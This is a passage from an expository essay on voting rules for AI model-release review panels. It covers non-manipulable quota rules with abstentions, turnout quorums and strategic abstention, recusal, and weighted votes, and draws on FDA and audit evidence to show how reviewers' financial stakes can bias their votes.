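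We can also use the grid to count the rules. In the bottom-left cell, everyone abstains. If that cell is a release, every cell to its right must also be a release, which settles the bottom row. If it is a hold, every cell above it must also be a hold, which settles the left-hand column. Either way, the unsettled cells form a triangle one size smaller, whose bottom-left cell can again be either a release or a hold. The triangle for seven reviewers is eight cells wide, so there are eight choices. Every series of choices satisfies the condition, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The rule in the grid above comes from the choices H, H, H, R, R, H, H, R.

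Each of the eight choices settles one cell on the sloping edge of the triangle, where nobody abstains. A five-of-seven rule must hold a model there on 0 to 4 approvals and release it on 5, 6 or 7, so exactly five of the choices must be H. There are 56 ways to arrange them. A company that announced a five-of-seven vote without mentioning abstentions could therefore mean any of 56 non-manipulable rules.

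The corners of the staircase are enough to identify a rule. In the grid above, the corners are three approvals with one objection and five approvals with two objections, which are the least favourable votes that still lead to release. The company releases the model whenever the vote is at least as favourable as one of these. Freixas and Zwicker (2009) used such minimal winning combinations to count anonymous systems of yes, no and abstain votes in *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval*.

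### Why no rule is missing

Every extended quota method meets the staircase condition and is non-manipulable. Suppose such a method releases a model at the quota kᵢ. At every earlier quota, there were too few objections to hold the model. If one more reviewer approves, or one fewer objects, there are still too few objections at those quotas, so the company still releases the model at kᵢ or sooner.

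In the other direction, Basile and colleagues give formulas that turn any staircase into a sequence of quotas. For example, the choices HHHRRHHR start with H, which means that the default is hold, so the sequence ends in 8. The other quotas come from the runs of equal letters, leaving out the last run. Each run of H's gives the number of H's up to the end of that run, and each run of R's gives eight minus the number of R's up to the end of that run. Here the runs give 3, 6 and 5. Reversing these and adding the final 8 gives (5, 6, 3, 8). The same steps work for every staircase, so the quota sequences cover every non-manipulable rule.

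Basile and colleagues first proved the theorem without the grid. They began with votes in which nobody abstains, where Moulin's result supplies the first quota. They then considered the votes that this quota leaves undecided and whose outcome differs from the default, and picked those with the fewest abstentions. The people who take a side in such a vote form a smaller panel, which must have its own quota. Repeating the argument on smaller and smaller panels produces the whole sequence of quotas.

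### Setting a quota for each number of abstentions

Lahiri and Pramanik had already described the same rules differently in a 2017 discussion paper. In their description, the outcome is the default if the number of abstentions reaches a set limit. Below that limit, the rule has a separate quota for each possible number of people who take a side. They call such a rule a quota rule with an indifference default.

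In this form, (5, 3, 8) becomes a short schedule. If five or more reviewers abstain, the company holds the model. Otherwise the number of approvals it needs depends on how many reviewers take a side:

| Reviewers who take a side | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When one more reviewer takes a side, the number of approvals needed must either stay the same or rise by one. If it rose by two, a reviewer who approved instead of abstaining could turn a release into a hold. If it fell, a reviewer who objected instead of abstaining could turn a hold into a release.

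The quota sequence is usually shorter than the schedule. Basile and colleagues point out that the schedule for their 11-voter example contains ten quotas and the limit on abstentions, while the sequence (5, 2, 12) has three numbers. But a schedule may be more practical for a company's written policy, because a chair can count the people taking a side and look up the quota.

Lahiri and Pramanik also question a requirement that many theorists add, called unanimity or efficiency. It says that if at least one person prefers an option and everyone else is indifferent, the rule must choose that option. A panel of seven would then have to release a model on one approval and six abstentions. They argue that this is undesirable when a large share of voters are indifferent, because a few people would decide for everyone. Half of the 256 rules for seven reviewers satisfy the requirement, but (5, 8),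 (5, 0) and (5, 3, 8) do not. Their argument seems right for a release panel, since six abstentions may well mean that six reviewers had not seen enough evidence.

A further condition is much more restrictive. When one reviewer changes their report, either none of the others may end up worse off, or none may end up better off. On a panel of three or more, this forces the rule to give the same outcome whenever at least one reviewer approves and at least one objects. A quota of five on a panel of seven can't satisfy this condition, because five approvals and two objections lead to release, while four approvals and three objections lead to a hold.

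### Extensions of the theorem

A panel that can choose only between release and hold may include reviewers who would have preferred a limited release. Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao let voters rank such extra options, even though the rule can never choose them, in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2024; published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2025).

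These extra rankings can affect the outcome without giving anyone a reason to lie. In their example, two voters choose between a and b, and a third option, c, can't win. The rule chooses b if the first voter prefers b to a, or if the first voter is indifferent but likes c better than both. Otherwise it chooses a. The first voter's opinion of c matters only when that voter doesn't mind whether a or b wins, so misreporting it gains nothing.

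A release panel could use an anonymous version of this idea. Suppose the company counts an abstention as an approval if the reviewer would have preferred a limited release to both outcomes, and releases the model when the total number of approvals reaches five. Anyone who wants the model released still does best to approve, and anyone who wants it held still does best to object. This rule isn't among the 256, because it divides abstentions into two kinds.

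Basile and colleagues characterise all the anonymous rules that resist misreporting. One vote supports release at least as strongly as another if it has at least as many approvals, and if its total is still at least as large whichever kinds of abstention are added to the approvals. A rule is non-manipulable if strengthening the support for release never turns a release into a hold. In their example, which has 11 voters and three kinds of abstention, the first option corresponds to release. One vote that is just enough for this option has 2 approvals and 4, 0 and 3 abstentions of the three kinds. A vote with 3 approvals and 3, 1 and 4 abstentions is also enough, because the extra approval makes up for having one fewer abstention of the first kind.

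A company might also want separate quotas for two classes of reviewer, such as employees and outsiders. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) studies a related problem, in which a town chooses where to put a public facility. Some residents want it close to a particular spot, others want it far from one, and everyone knows who is in which group. When the choice comes down to two neighbouring sites, the left-hand site wins only if each group reaches its own quota. Such a rule is anonymous within each group but not across the whole town.

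All these results assume that the organiser knows who the voters are. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) instead lets people vote more than once under different names. It studies rules under which nobody gains by repeating their own vote and nobody loses by taking part. A duplicate vote can then neither help nor harm the person who casts it. Because voters in the paper are never indifferent between options, the duplicate must leave the outcome unchanged. The paper shows that all such rules are anonymous.

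Few rules for choosing between release and hold meet these conditions. If duplicate votes never matter, the outcome can depend only on whether anyone approves and whether anyone objects. Apart from rules that ignore the votes, this leaves a quota of one and a quota of n. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a similar result by Fioravanti and Massó for groups choosing a set of objects, where each object needs either one vote or everyone's. A five-of-seven panel therefore needs a fixed list of members, because a reviewer who could vote under a second name might supply the missing fifth approval.

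## Which approval procedures pass and which fail

A company can check a draft voting rule without working out its sequence of quotas by using the staircase condition of Basile and colleagues. Under this condition, a vote that leads to release must still lead to release if one abstention becomes an approval or one objection becomes an abstention. Most procedures a company might write meet this condition, but a majority vote with a minimum turnout, one of the most common committee rules, does not.

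### Procedures that pass

When all seven reviewers take a side, every procedure in this table requires five approvals for release. They differ only when some reviewers abstain.

| Procedure | 4 approve, 1 objects | 4 approve, 2 object | 3 approve, none object | 1 approves, none object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five approvals | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| Release unless three object | release | release | release | release |
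| At least four approvals and at most two objections | release | release | hold | hold |
| At least three more approvals than objections | release | hold | release | hold |
| At least five-sevenths of the votes cast | release | hold | release | release |

Reviewers cannot gain by misreporting their views under any of the five rules. The top two are the extended quota methods (5, 8) and (5, 0). The third rule releases a model on four approvals and two objections, and still releases it with one more approval (5–2) or one fewer objection (4–1).

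Under the margin rule, four approvals and one objection give a margin of three. One more approval or one fewer objection raises it to four. Lahiri and Pramanik take this family of rules from Peter Fishburn's book *The Theory of Social Choice*. A required margin of one gives simple majority rule, and a required margin of seven on a panel of seven means everyone must approve.

The share rule works in a similar way. If four of the five votes cast are approvals, the share is 80 percent. Adding a fifth approval raises it to 83 percent, and removing the objection raises it to 100 percent. The rule passes with either default.

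Under the share rule, one approval and six abstentions are enough to release a model. A company can fix this weakness by adding a second test, such as a minimum of four approvals. Joining two passing tests with "and" always gives another passing rule, because if a change can't make a vote fail either test, it can't make the vote fail the combined test. The same is true of "or". According to *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010), referendums in Germany and Hungary join two tests with "and", requiring a simple majority that also amounts to more than a quarter of the electorate.

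### Why a turnout requirement fails

A participation quorum, or minimum turnout, is a more familiar way to stop a handful of people from deciding. Suppose the company releases a model only if at least five reviewers take a side and more approve than object. With three approvals and two objections, the company releases the model. If one objector abstains instead, only four reviewers take a side and the company holds the model, so that reviewer gets the outcome they wanted by hiding their objection.

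Abstaining isn't always the right tactic, however. If three colleagues approve, two object and one abstains, a reviewer who wants the model held must object to tie the vote at 3–3. Abstaining would leave the vote at 3–2 with a quorum, and the company would release the model. The best report therefore depends on what the others do, which the reviewer has to guess.

Wrong guesses about how others will vote can produce a result that most of the panel opposes. Suppose four reviewers want to hold the model and three want to release it. If all four object, the company holds the model. If two of them abstain in the hope of breaking the quorum while the other two object, the vote is 3–2 for release, the five votes just meet the quorum, and the company releases the model.

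Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, modeled large referendums where nobody knows exactly how many people will vote. A vote for the status quo can prevent a narrow defeat, but it can also complete the quorum for a majority that wants change. They proved that the second case is more likely, even when voters expect turnout to reach the quorum. A release panel is much smaller, and its members may know one another's views, which probably makes it easier to tell when abstaining will work.

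The manipulation also prevents organisers from interpreting abstentions, since some of them are disguised votes against (Pauly 2013, *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*). On a release panel, the company might see three approvals, one objection and three abstentions, and not learn that one of the abstainers had also found a serious fault.

If the company lets the chief executive decide whenever the panel lacks a quorum, reviewers who want release may have a reason to abstain. Suppose two reviewers would approve and three would object, which would normally mean hold. If one of the two expects the chief executive to approve, that reviewer can abstain, break the quorum and get the model released. Pauly describes a similar arrangement in Dutch cities, where the council votes on a proposal if turnout in a local referendum is too low.

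A participation quorum does no harm if the rule allows no objections. "Release if nobody objects and at least five take a side" passes, because it amounts to requiring at least five approvals and no objections. A quorum is also harmless when the company already requires at least as many approvals as the quorum requires participants. A quorum causes problems when an objection can help to meet it.

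One draft rule requires approval from a majority of the whole panel and requires at least five reviewers to take a side. If four reviewers approve and nobody objects, the model is not released, but one objection would meet the five-reviewer minimum and release it. An objection can never stop a release under this rule, and sometimes it makes one possible. Pauly notes that voters under a rule like this have a best choice whatever the others do, but for opponents of change that choice is to abstain.

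### Quorum-breaking in practice

According to Laruelle and Valenciano, the quorum in the US Congress required a minimum number of yes and no votes until 1890, so members could prevent a quorum by declining to vote. Speaker Thomas Reed replaced it with a quorum that counts the members present. A company could likewise count abstaining reviewers towards its quorum, but an objector could still prevent a quorum by staying away.

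Texas Democrats did that in August 2025, when Republicans wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts. The Texas House has 150 members and needs 100 present to do business. Republicans held 88 seats (CBS News, *Texas House Democrats return to Austin as Republicans resume redistricting effort*). Most of the Democrats left the state, and attendance stayed around 95 for two weeks (The Texas Tribune, 2025). They didn't have the votes to defeat the map on the floor, but they delayed it by staying away. When they returned, the House had a quorum again and could move ahead with the map. In May 2026 the state's supreme court rejected an attempt to expel members over the walkout (Kupfer, *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to expel Democrats for blocking gerrymander*).

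A missing quorum on a release panel might similarly only postpone the decision until the next meeting, but even that delay helps a reviewer who wants the model held and hurts a company racing a competitor.

In a referendum with a turnout quorum, opponents can defeat a proposal by staying home. Maniquet and Morelli consider Italy's 2005 votes on fertility treatment and stem cell research the clearest case. The Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain, and only about a quarter of eligible voters turned out. About 88 percent of those who voted wanted to remove limits on research, but the proposal failed for lack of a quorum. Nobody can tell how many of the absentees were opponents following this advice and how many were not interested.

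The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* gives a more extreme example. If 48 percent of voters support a proposal, 5 percent oppose it and 47 percent intend to abstain, the opponents can defeat it by staying at home. The commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends against any quorum in referendums.

The problem may already affect AI companies. Delaware's default rule for board committees also requires a majority of members to attend. Suppose only four members of a seven-person committee are available to vote on halting a release, and three want to halt it but the fourth doesn't. If the fourth stays away, the other three fall short of a quorum and can't halt the release. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee follows the default rule, one absence could block a halt in the same way.

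### Requiring support instead of turnout

Pauly, like Maniquet and Morelli, recommends fixing the problem by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour of change. On the panel of seven, the company could release a model if more reviewers approve than object and at least three approve. Three approvals and two objections lead to release, and the result is the same if one objector abstains, so an objector gains nothing by abstaining. Pauly also cites a comparison of European countries by Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães in which only participation quorums reduced turnout.

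The repair is less effective when voting takes effort. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) compares equally strict quorums of both kinds in a model that includes this effort. In one type of stable equilibrium, supporters of the status quo strategically abstain. A reviewer who expects too few approvals for release has little reason to spend a week reading test results in order to object. The approval minimum is still not manipulable in the formal sense, because the definition ignores the effort of voting. But because reviewers may abstain, a company should require them to vote as part of their job.

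Laruelle and Valenciano suggest an alternative for voters who can be present or absent. It counts an absence as a vote against but leaves anyone who attends and abstains out of the calculation. On a panel of seven using majority rule, approvals would have to exceed half of everyone except the abstainers. Three approvals, one objection, one absence and two abstentions would lead to release, because three is more than half of five. The result would be the same if the objector stayed away. The rule has a kind of turnout requirement, since release is impossible unless at least four reviewers either approve or attend and abstain. They knew of no parliament that used it, but it could suit a release panel that wants to distinguish a reviewer who stepped aside from one who did not turn up.

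### What silence does

A company choosing among the rules that pass still has to decide what effect an abstention has. Of the 36 possible combinations of approvals and objections, 15 have fewer than five approvals and fewer than three objections. In all 15, the rule "at least five approvals" blocks the release, while "release unless three object" allows it.

How a rule treats reviewers who don't vote could easily matter more than the size of the quota. If the company sends out a long safety report two days before the deadline and most reviewers don't finish it, "release unless three object" lets the model go ahead. Under "at least five approvals", the company has a reason to send the report earlier, and it can set deadlines for reviewers and replace those who don't vote.

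Lahiri and Pramanik apply the theory to elections, where treating abstention as indifference makes sense because many abstainers may not care who wins. This doesn't fit a reviewer who abstains because there is too little evidence. If that reviewer would rather wait for more tests than release the model now, the truthful report is an objection. Abstaining under "release unless three object" would then be a mistake, because it has the same effect as approving.

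Some uncertain reviewers are indifferent because the expected benefits and harms look about equal to them. Others want whatever their better-informed colleagues want, which isn't one of the three preferences in the theory. A ballot with one box for abstention can't distinguish between these two groups. The company could add a box marked "not enough evidence" and count it as an objection. This wouldn't create any new way to manipulate the vote, because ticking the box would have the same effect as objecting. The company would learn which objections more testing might resolve, and the burden of proof would fall on those who want to release the model.

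### Recusal and a changing panel

A reviewer with a conflict of interest may have to step aside from the decision, or recuse. If release always requires five approvals from a panel of seven, a shareholder on the panel who wants the model released makes release harder by properly recusing, because five of the remaining six reviewers must then approve. After a second recusal, all five remaining reviewers must approve.

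An alternative is to lower the quota as reviewers step aside. If recusal is voluntary, it is another report that a reviewer can choose strategically, so the whole schedule of quotas has to satisfy the staircase condition. A quota of five-sevenths of the participating reviewers, rounded up, satisfies it. This requires five approvals out of six, four out of five and three out of four. A schedule that required three approvals out of five but five out of six would fail, because a sixth reviewer who joined a three-to-two vote and approved would turn a release into a hold.

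If the company uses a register of shareholdings and contracts to decide recusals before the vote, reviewers don't choose whether to take part. Each possible panel then needs only a non-manipulable rule, and the quotas for different panel sizes don't have to be related. But reviewers might still influence the decision by choosing what to disclose. A simpler option is to appoint substitutes in advance, so that seven people always vote and the quota never changes.

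Vacancies cause a related problem, because rules that are equivalent for seven reviewers can give different results when the panel shrinks. Suppose two people leave and the other five each approve or object. "At least five approvals" then requires all five to approve, "release unless three object" requires only three approvals, and "five-sevenths of votes cast" requires four. A company that describes its rule only as "five of seven" should say which of these it means.

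### Giving some reviewers more power

The rules so far are anonymous, so an approval from an employee with shares counts as much as one from an independent specialist. On a panel of three independent reviewers and four employees, for example, a company can count the two groups' approvals differently without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

| Rule | 1 independent and 4 employees approve | 2 independents and 3 employees approve | 3 independents and 1 employee approve |
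|---|---|---|---|
| Any five approvals | release | release | hold |
| Independents have two votes each, and release needs seven of the ten votes | hold | release | release |
| At least two independents and three employees | hold | release | hold |

The weighted rule passes because an approval can only add to the total in favour. The rule with a minimum from each group passes because another approval can't take either group below its minimum. The company could also give one independent reviewer a veto by requiring five approvals that include that person's. All three rules are forms of voting by committees, in which the company lists the groups whose approval is enough.

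Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, handled abstentions with extended committees, where the list of sufficient groups can depend on who abstains. In Lahiri and Pramanik's restatement of the requirements, a group that can secure release over someone's objection must also be able to do so when that person abstains, and a group that can't secure release with someone's approval must not be able to do so when that person abstains. These requirements apply the staircase condition to named people instead of totals.

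Larsson and Svensson's rules must also satisfy the unanimity requirement. Lahiri and Pramanik drop this requirement, which allows a company to hold a model whenever certain people abstain. They show that if one reviewer's abstention can turn a possible release into an automatic hold, every group that could otherwise secure release must include that reviewer.

A company could easily break this requirement. Suppose it counts a vote as valid only if its one outside reviewer approves or objects, but then any five approvals are enough for release. If five employees approve, the outside reviewer can't stop the release by objecting but can stop it by abstaining. The rule gives the outsider a veto that works only if the outsider conceals an objection, so it would be better to make the veto explicit.

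### Whether votes should be equal

The case for unequal votes is strongest when everyone knows which reviewers have conflicts of interest. If all four employees hold shares and favour release, they need to persuade only one of the three independents under a five-of-seven rule. They would need to persuade two under either the weighted rule or the group minimum in the table. Both of these rules reduce the employees' influence over the outcome, but neither makes them more likely to vote according to what they believe about safety.

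Expertise can also justify unequal votes, but experts often have a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to give them less weight. The employees who built and tested the model may understand it best and also have the most to gain from its release, and there is no obvious formula for reflecting both facts in a single weight. Expertise also varies by subject, so a biologist who deserves extra weight on biological risks may deserve very little on a model's ability to break into computer systems.

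With equal votes, nobody needs to make these judgements. In most cases the company would set the weights, and it could choose them to get the result it wants. Equal votes are also easier for outsiders to check. A veto can make the whole decision depend on one person's caution, mood or susceptibility to pressure.

Of these options, requiring a minimum number of approvals from each group seems the most defensible for a panel with known conflicts. The company has to decide who counts as independent, which it can do with a published test such as owning no shares and receiving no pay from the company, but it doesn't have to put a number on how much weight a conflicted expert's opinion should get. The drawback is that either group can block a release, since two independent experts or two employees can hold the model by refusing to approve it.

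### Why favouring hold means treating the options unequally

Treating reviewers equally is different from neutrality, which means treating release and hold equally. If all approvers and objectors switched their votes, a neutral rule would have to reverse the result.

A quota of five isn't neutral. With four approvals and three objections, the company holds the model. If every reviewer switches their vote, there are three approvals and four objections. Neutrality would then require the company to release the model, but it still holds it.

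The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule meets four conditions (May's theorem). The rule must give a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes. It must treat voters equally, and it must treat the options equally. It must also be positively responsive, which means that when an option is tied or ahead, one voter's move in its favour makes it win outright.

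If reviewers can abstain, a panel that must always choose between release and hold can't be neutral. When three reviewers approve, three object and one abstains, swapping the approvals and objections leaves the totals unchanged, but neutrality requires a different outcome. The same problem arises when everyone abstains. None of the 256 non-manipulable rules for seven reviewers is neutral, since each has a default.

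Pauly keeps neutrality by weakening positive responsiveness and allowing a third outcome, an invalid vote. An option wins if it has a majority and reaches a minimum number of votes. A company could release a model on five approvals, reject it on five objections, and otherwise declare no decision. However, a model with no decision stays unreleased, so in practice the rule favours holding the model back as much as a plain quota of five does.

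Whether this is a defect depends on the stakes. Neutrality makes sense in an election between two candidates, where neither has a prior claim to win. A company that holds a frontier model today can still release it next month, but it may not be able to undo the harm from a bad release. That seems a good enough reason to favour hold, provided the company says so openly and accepts that three reviewers will sometimes overrule four.

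### Drawing the quota at random

A company that can't settle on a quota could choose one at random. For example, it could collect the votes and then draw a quota of four, five or six with equal probability. Under each of these quotas, a reviewer never does worse by voting truthfully than by misreporting, so the same is true of the lottery, as long as the votes can't influence the draw.

The lottery also lets a vote affect the outcome in more cases. A reviewer has a one-third chance of being pivotal when three, four or five of the other six approve, whereas under a fixed quota of five, a reviewer is pivotal only when exactly four of the others approve. If every quota from one to seven had some chance of selection, a vote could always affect the outcome, and a false vote would always risk an outcome the reviewer likes less. But the company would then sometimes release a model that six of its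 seven reviewers wanted to hold, which is hard to justify as a way to get more truthful votes. Choosing only among strict quotas avoids that, although the public would still have to trust the company to run the draw fairly.

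## What a truthful vote reveals when a reviewer has a private stake

A company whose reviewers own its shares could defend its panel by pointing to the voting rule. The defence would run like this:

1. Under a quota rule, no reviewer can get a preferred outcome by misreporting what they want.
2. Reviewers therefore vote truthfully, whatever they stand to gain.
3. A reviewer who truthfully approves a model believes it is safe enough to release.
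4. If five of seven reviewers approve, five experts believe the model is safe enough.

Step 1 is a theorem. Step 2 mostly follows from it, although a reviewer who doesn't expect their vote to change the outcome loses nothing by voting falsely. Step 3 is wrong, because a truthful approval shows only that the reviewer wants release. Step 4 depends on step 3, so the defence fails.

The argument sounds plausible because "truthful" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3, from a vote that matches the reviewer's preference to one that matches the reviewer's judgement.

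### How a stake changes the risk a reviewer accepts

A small model shows how far apart preference and judgement can be. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that release leads to disaster at p. The public gains a benefit B if there is no disaster and suffers a loss L if there is one. Release also brings the reviewer a private stake s, whatever happens afterwards, and holding the model is worth zero. The reviewer wants release, and approves it, when

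(1 − p)B − pL + s > 0.

Solving for p gives the highest risk the reviewer will accept:

p < (B + s) / (B + L).

Suppose B is 1 and L is 99, so a disaster would do 99 times as much harm as a successful release does good. A reviewer with no stake approves if the risk is below 1 percent. A stake of 1, equal to the value the reviewer places on the public benefit, raises the limit to 2 percent.

| Private stake | Example | Highest risk accepted |
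|---|---|---|
| −1 | would lose heavily from release | none |
| −0.5 | owns shares in a rival company | 0.5% |
| 0 | no stake | 1% |
| 1 | owns shares in the company | 2% |
| 4 | owns many more shares in the company | 5% |

Now suppose all seven reviewers put the risk at 1.5 percent and each has a stake of 1. For the public, release is worth 0.985 − 1.485, or −0.5. Each reviewer also gains 1 privately, for a net gain of 0.5, so all seven approve. Every vote is truthful in the theorem's sense, and the company releases a model that all seven expect to do more harm than good. Even a quota of seven would not prevent the release.

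When reviewers are divided, private stakes held by two of them can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose the seven estimates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5 percent. Without stakes, three reviewers approve and the company withholds the model. If the reviewers at 1.2 and 1.4 percent each have a stake of 1, they also approve, and with five approvals the company releases it.

The size of s depends on how much weight a reviewer gives the public, as well as on their money. If two reviewers own the same number of shares but one gives the public half as much weight as the other, that reviewer's s is twice as large. A list of shareholdings is therefore not enough to determine s.

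A disaster would also hurt the share price, but that threat does little to restore a shareholder's caution. Suppose a reviewer's shares gain g if release goes well and lose h if it ends in disaster. The shareholder accepts the same 1 percent risk as a disinterested colleague only if h is 99 times g, the same ratio as the public's loss to its benefit. But shares can't lose more than their whole value. If a successful release would add 10 percent to the holding and a disaster would wipe it out, h is only ten times g. With g equal to 1, the shareholder then accepts a risk of up to 1.8 percent.

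Fear of blame instead lowers the risk a reviewer will accept. A reviewer who expects to be vilified after a disaster, and minds that about as much as the disaster itself, in effect doubles L and accepts a risk of only about 0.5 percent.

Reviewers with no stake can also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. One who puts L at 19 accepts a risk of up to 5 percent, while one who puts it at 199 accepts only 0.5 percent. Even a disinterested approval therefore combines a belief about the risk with a view of how much risk is worth taking. A company could partly separate the two by publishing the risk it is prepared to accept and asking reviewers only whether the model falls below it. A reviewer who thought the risk was higher but approved out of self-interest would then be lying. Some reviewers would refuse to lie, but the others would gain as much from approving as before.

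### What an outsider can infer from a vote

Someone who knew a reviewer's stake could still learn something from the vote. If a shareholder with a stake of 1 objects, they put the risk at 2 percent or more. That is more alarming than an objection from a disinterested colleague, whose estimate may be only 1 percent. An approval from a reviewer with a stake of −0.5 is especially reassuring, because it implies an estimate below 0.5 percent. Votes against a reviewer's own interest are the most informative, but a quota rule gives them no extra weight.

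Asking reviewers for risk scores doesn't stop those with a private stake from gaining by misreporting. Even the rule based on the fifth-lowest score removes the incentive to misreport only if each reviewer wants release exactly when their own score meets the cut-off. A stake breaks this condition. If the cut-off is 1 percent, a shareholder who believes the risk is 1.5 percent may still want release, and can make it more likely by reporting 1 percent.

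No other rule that relies only on reviewers' reports can do better. For example, a disinterested reviewer who puts the risk at 0.5 percent and a shareholder who puts it at 1.5 percent both want release, so any report that would help one get it would help the other too. To treat them differently, the company has to change what they stand to gain or check their reports against something else.

### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

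The closest evidence on how much stakes matter in practice comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its committees of outside experts vote in public on whether the agency should approve particular drugs, and members must tell the agency about their financial ties. The votes are only advisory, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a study of 409 meetings, found that 88 percent of the agency's actions agreed with the committees' votes. Nobody records what members privately believe about a drug, so researchers compare the votes of members with and without financial ties.

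In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings that 16 committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, yet the transcripts showed only 22 recusals. Seventy-six of the meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. In votes that were not unanimous, people with any financial conflict were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting who had none.

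People with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug, although the stake model predicts the opposite. People with ties to the maker itself appeared less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out people with the heaviest ties to the maker. They also suggest that any industry tie may be a sign of a favourable attitude to industry, in which case the money itself might not be changing votes.

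The researchers then recounted the votes without the conflicted voters. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings and more favourable at 8, and it stayed the same at 4. The overall result never switched between favourable and unfavourable.

The result was different at a 2005 meeting outside their sample, where a committee considered the safety of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Voters who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for voters without conflicts. Without the conflicted voters, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

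The recount is also a fairly lenient test for a release panel. The typical FDA meeting had about nine committee members and four voting consultants, and 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. On a panel of seven, one self-interested vote to approve is more likely to decide the outcome.

A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the company seeking approval had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the company, a member with that interest would have about a 60 percent chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times as high, which would make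 the chance about 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with none.

This fits the stake model better, since someone with money in several competing firms may gain little overall when one of them succeeds. It is also a problem for an AI company that fills a panel with its own employees, whose jobs and shares usually tie them to a single developer.

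*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, another study of the FDA's drug committees, had mixed results. It found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, but with a broader definition, people with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. It found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as expertise, influenced their votes.

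None of these studies assigned financial ties at random. A drug company may hire experts who already think well of its products, and they might have voted the same way without the money. The evidence supports a modest average bias towards approval, which may be much larger among people who work closely with one company. It doesn't show how much of that bias would disappear without the financial ties.

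### When the stake depends on the report

An expert who owns shares gains from the outcome. The theorem about quota rules doesn't cover an outside reviewer who hopes for more work from the company, because that reviewer has a stake in how they vote.

Suppose an approval improves a reviewer's prospects of reappointment by an amount worth t, whether or not the company releases the model. If the reviewer's vote is pivotal with probability q, the reviewer approves when

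q[(1 − p)B − pL + s] + t > 0.

The highest acceptable risk is now (B + s + t/q) / (B + L). With no other stake, a t of only 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of being pivotal, the limit is 2 percent, the same as for a shareholder with a stake of 1. If the chance of being pivotal is one in fifty, the limit rises to 6 percent. A small reward for approving can therefore matter more than a large shareholding when a reviewer's vote rarely decides anything. (The calculation assumes that being pivotal tells the reviewer nothing new about the risk.)

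The best evidence on this kind of stake comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly reports from private auditors they chose and paid. The rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

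Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
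- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

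The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In the stake model, a conflicted reviewer might sincerely come to believe in a lower p, as well as accept more risk. That bias would be hard to correct with financial incentives, because the reviewer would not be aware of misreporting. In Gujarat, however, the same firms changed their reports when their incentives changed, so much of the misreporting must have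 been responsive to incentives.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the treated plants got them together. When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others. This suggests that the payments helped, though the researchers didn't assign them separately at random. Some false reporting continued, and the two-year study was too short to rule out that auditors and engineers would eventually learn to collude.

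### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI companies are now adopting the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

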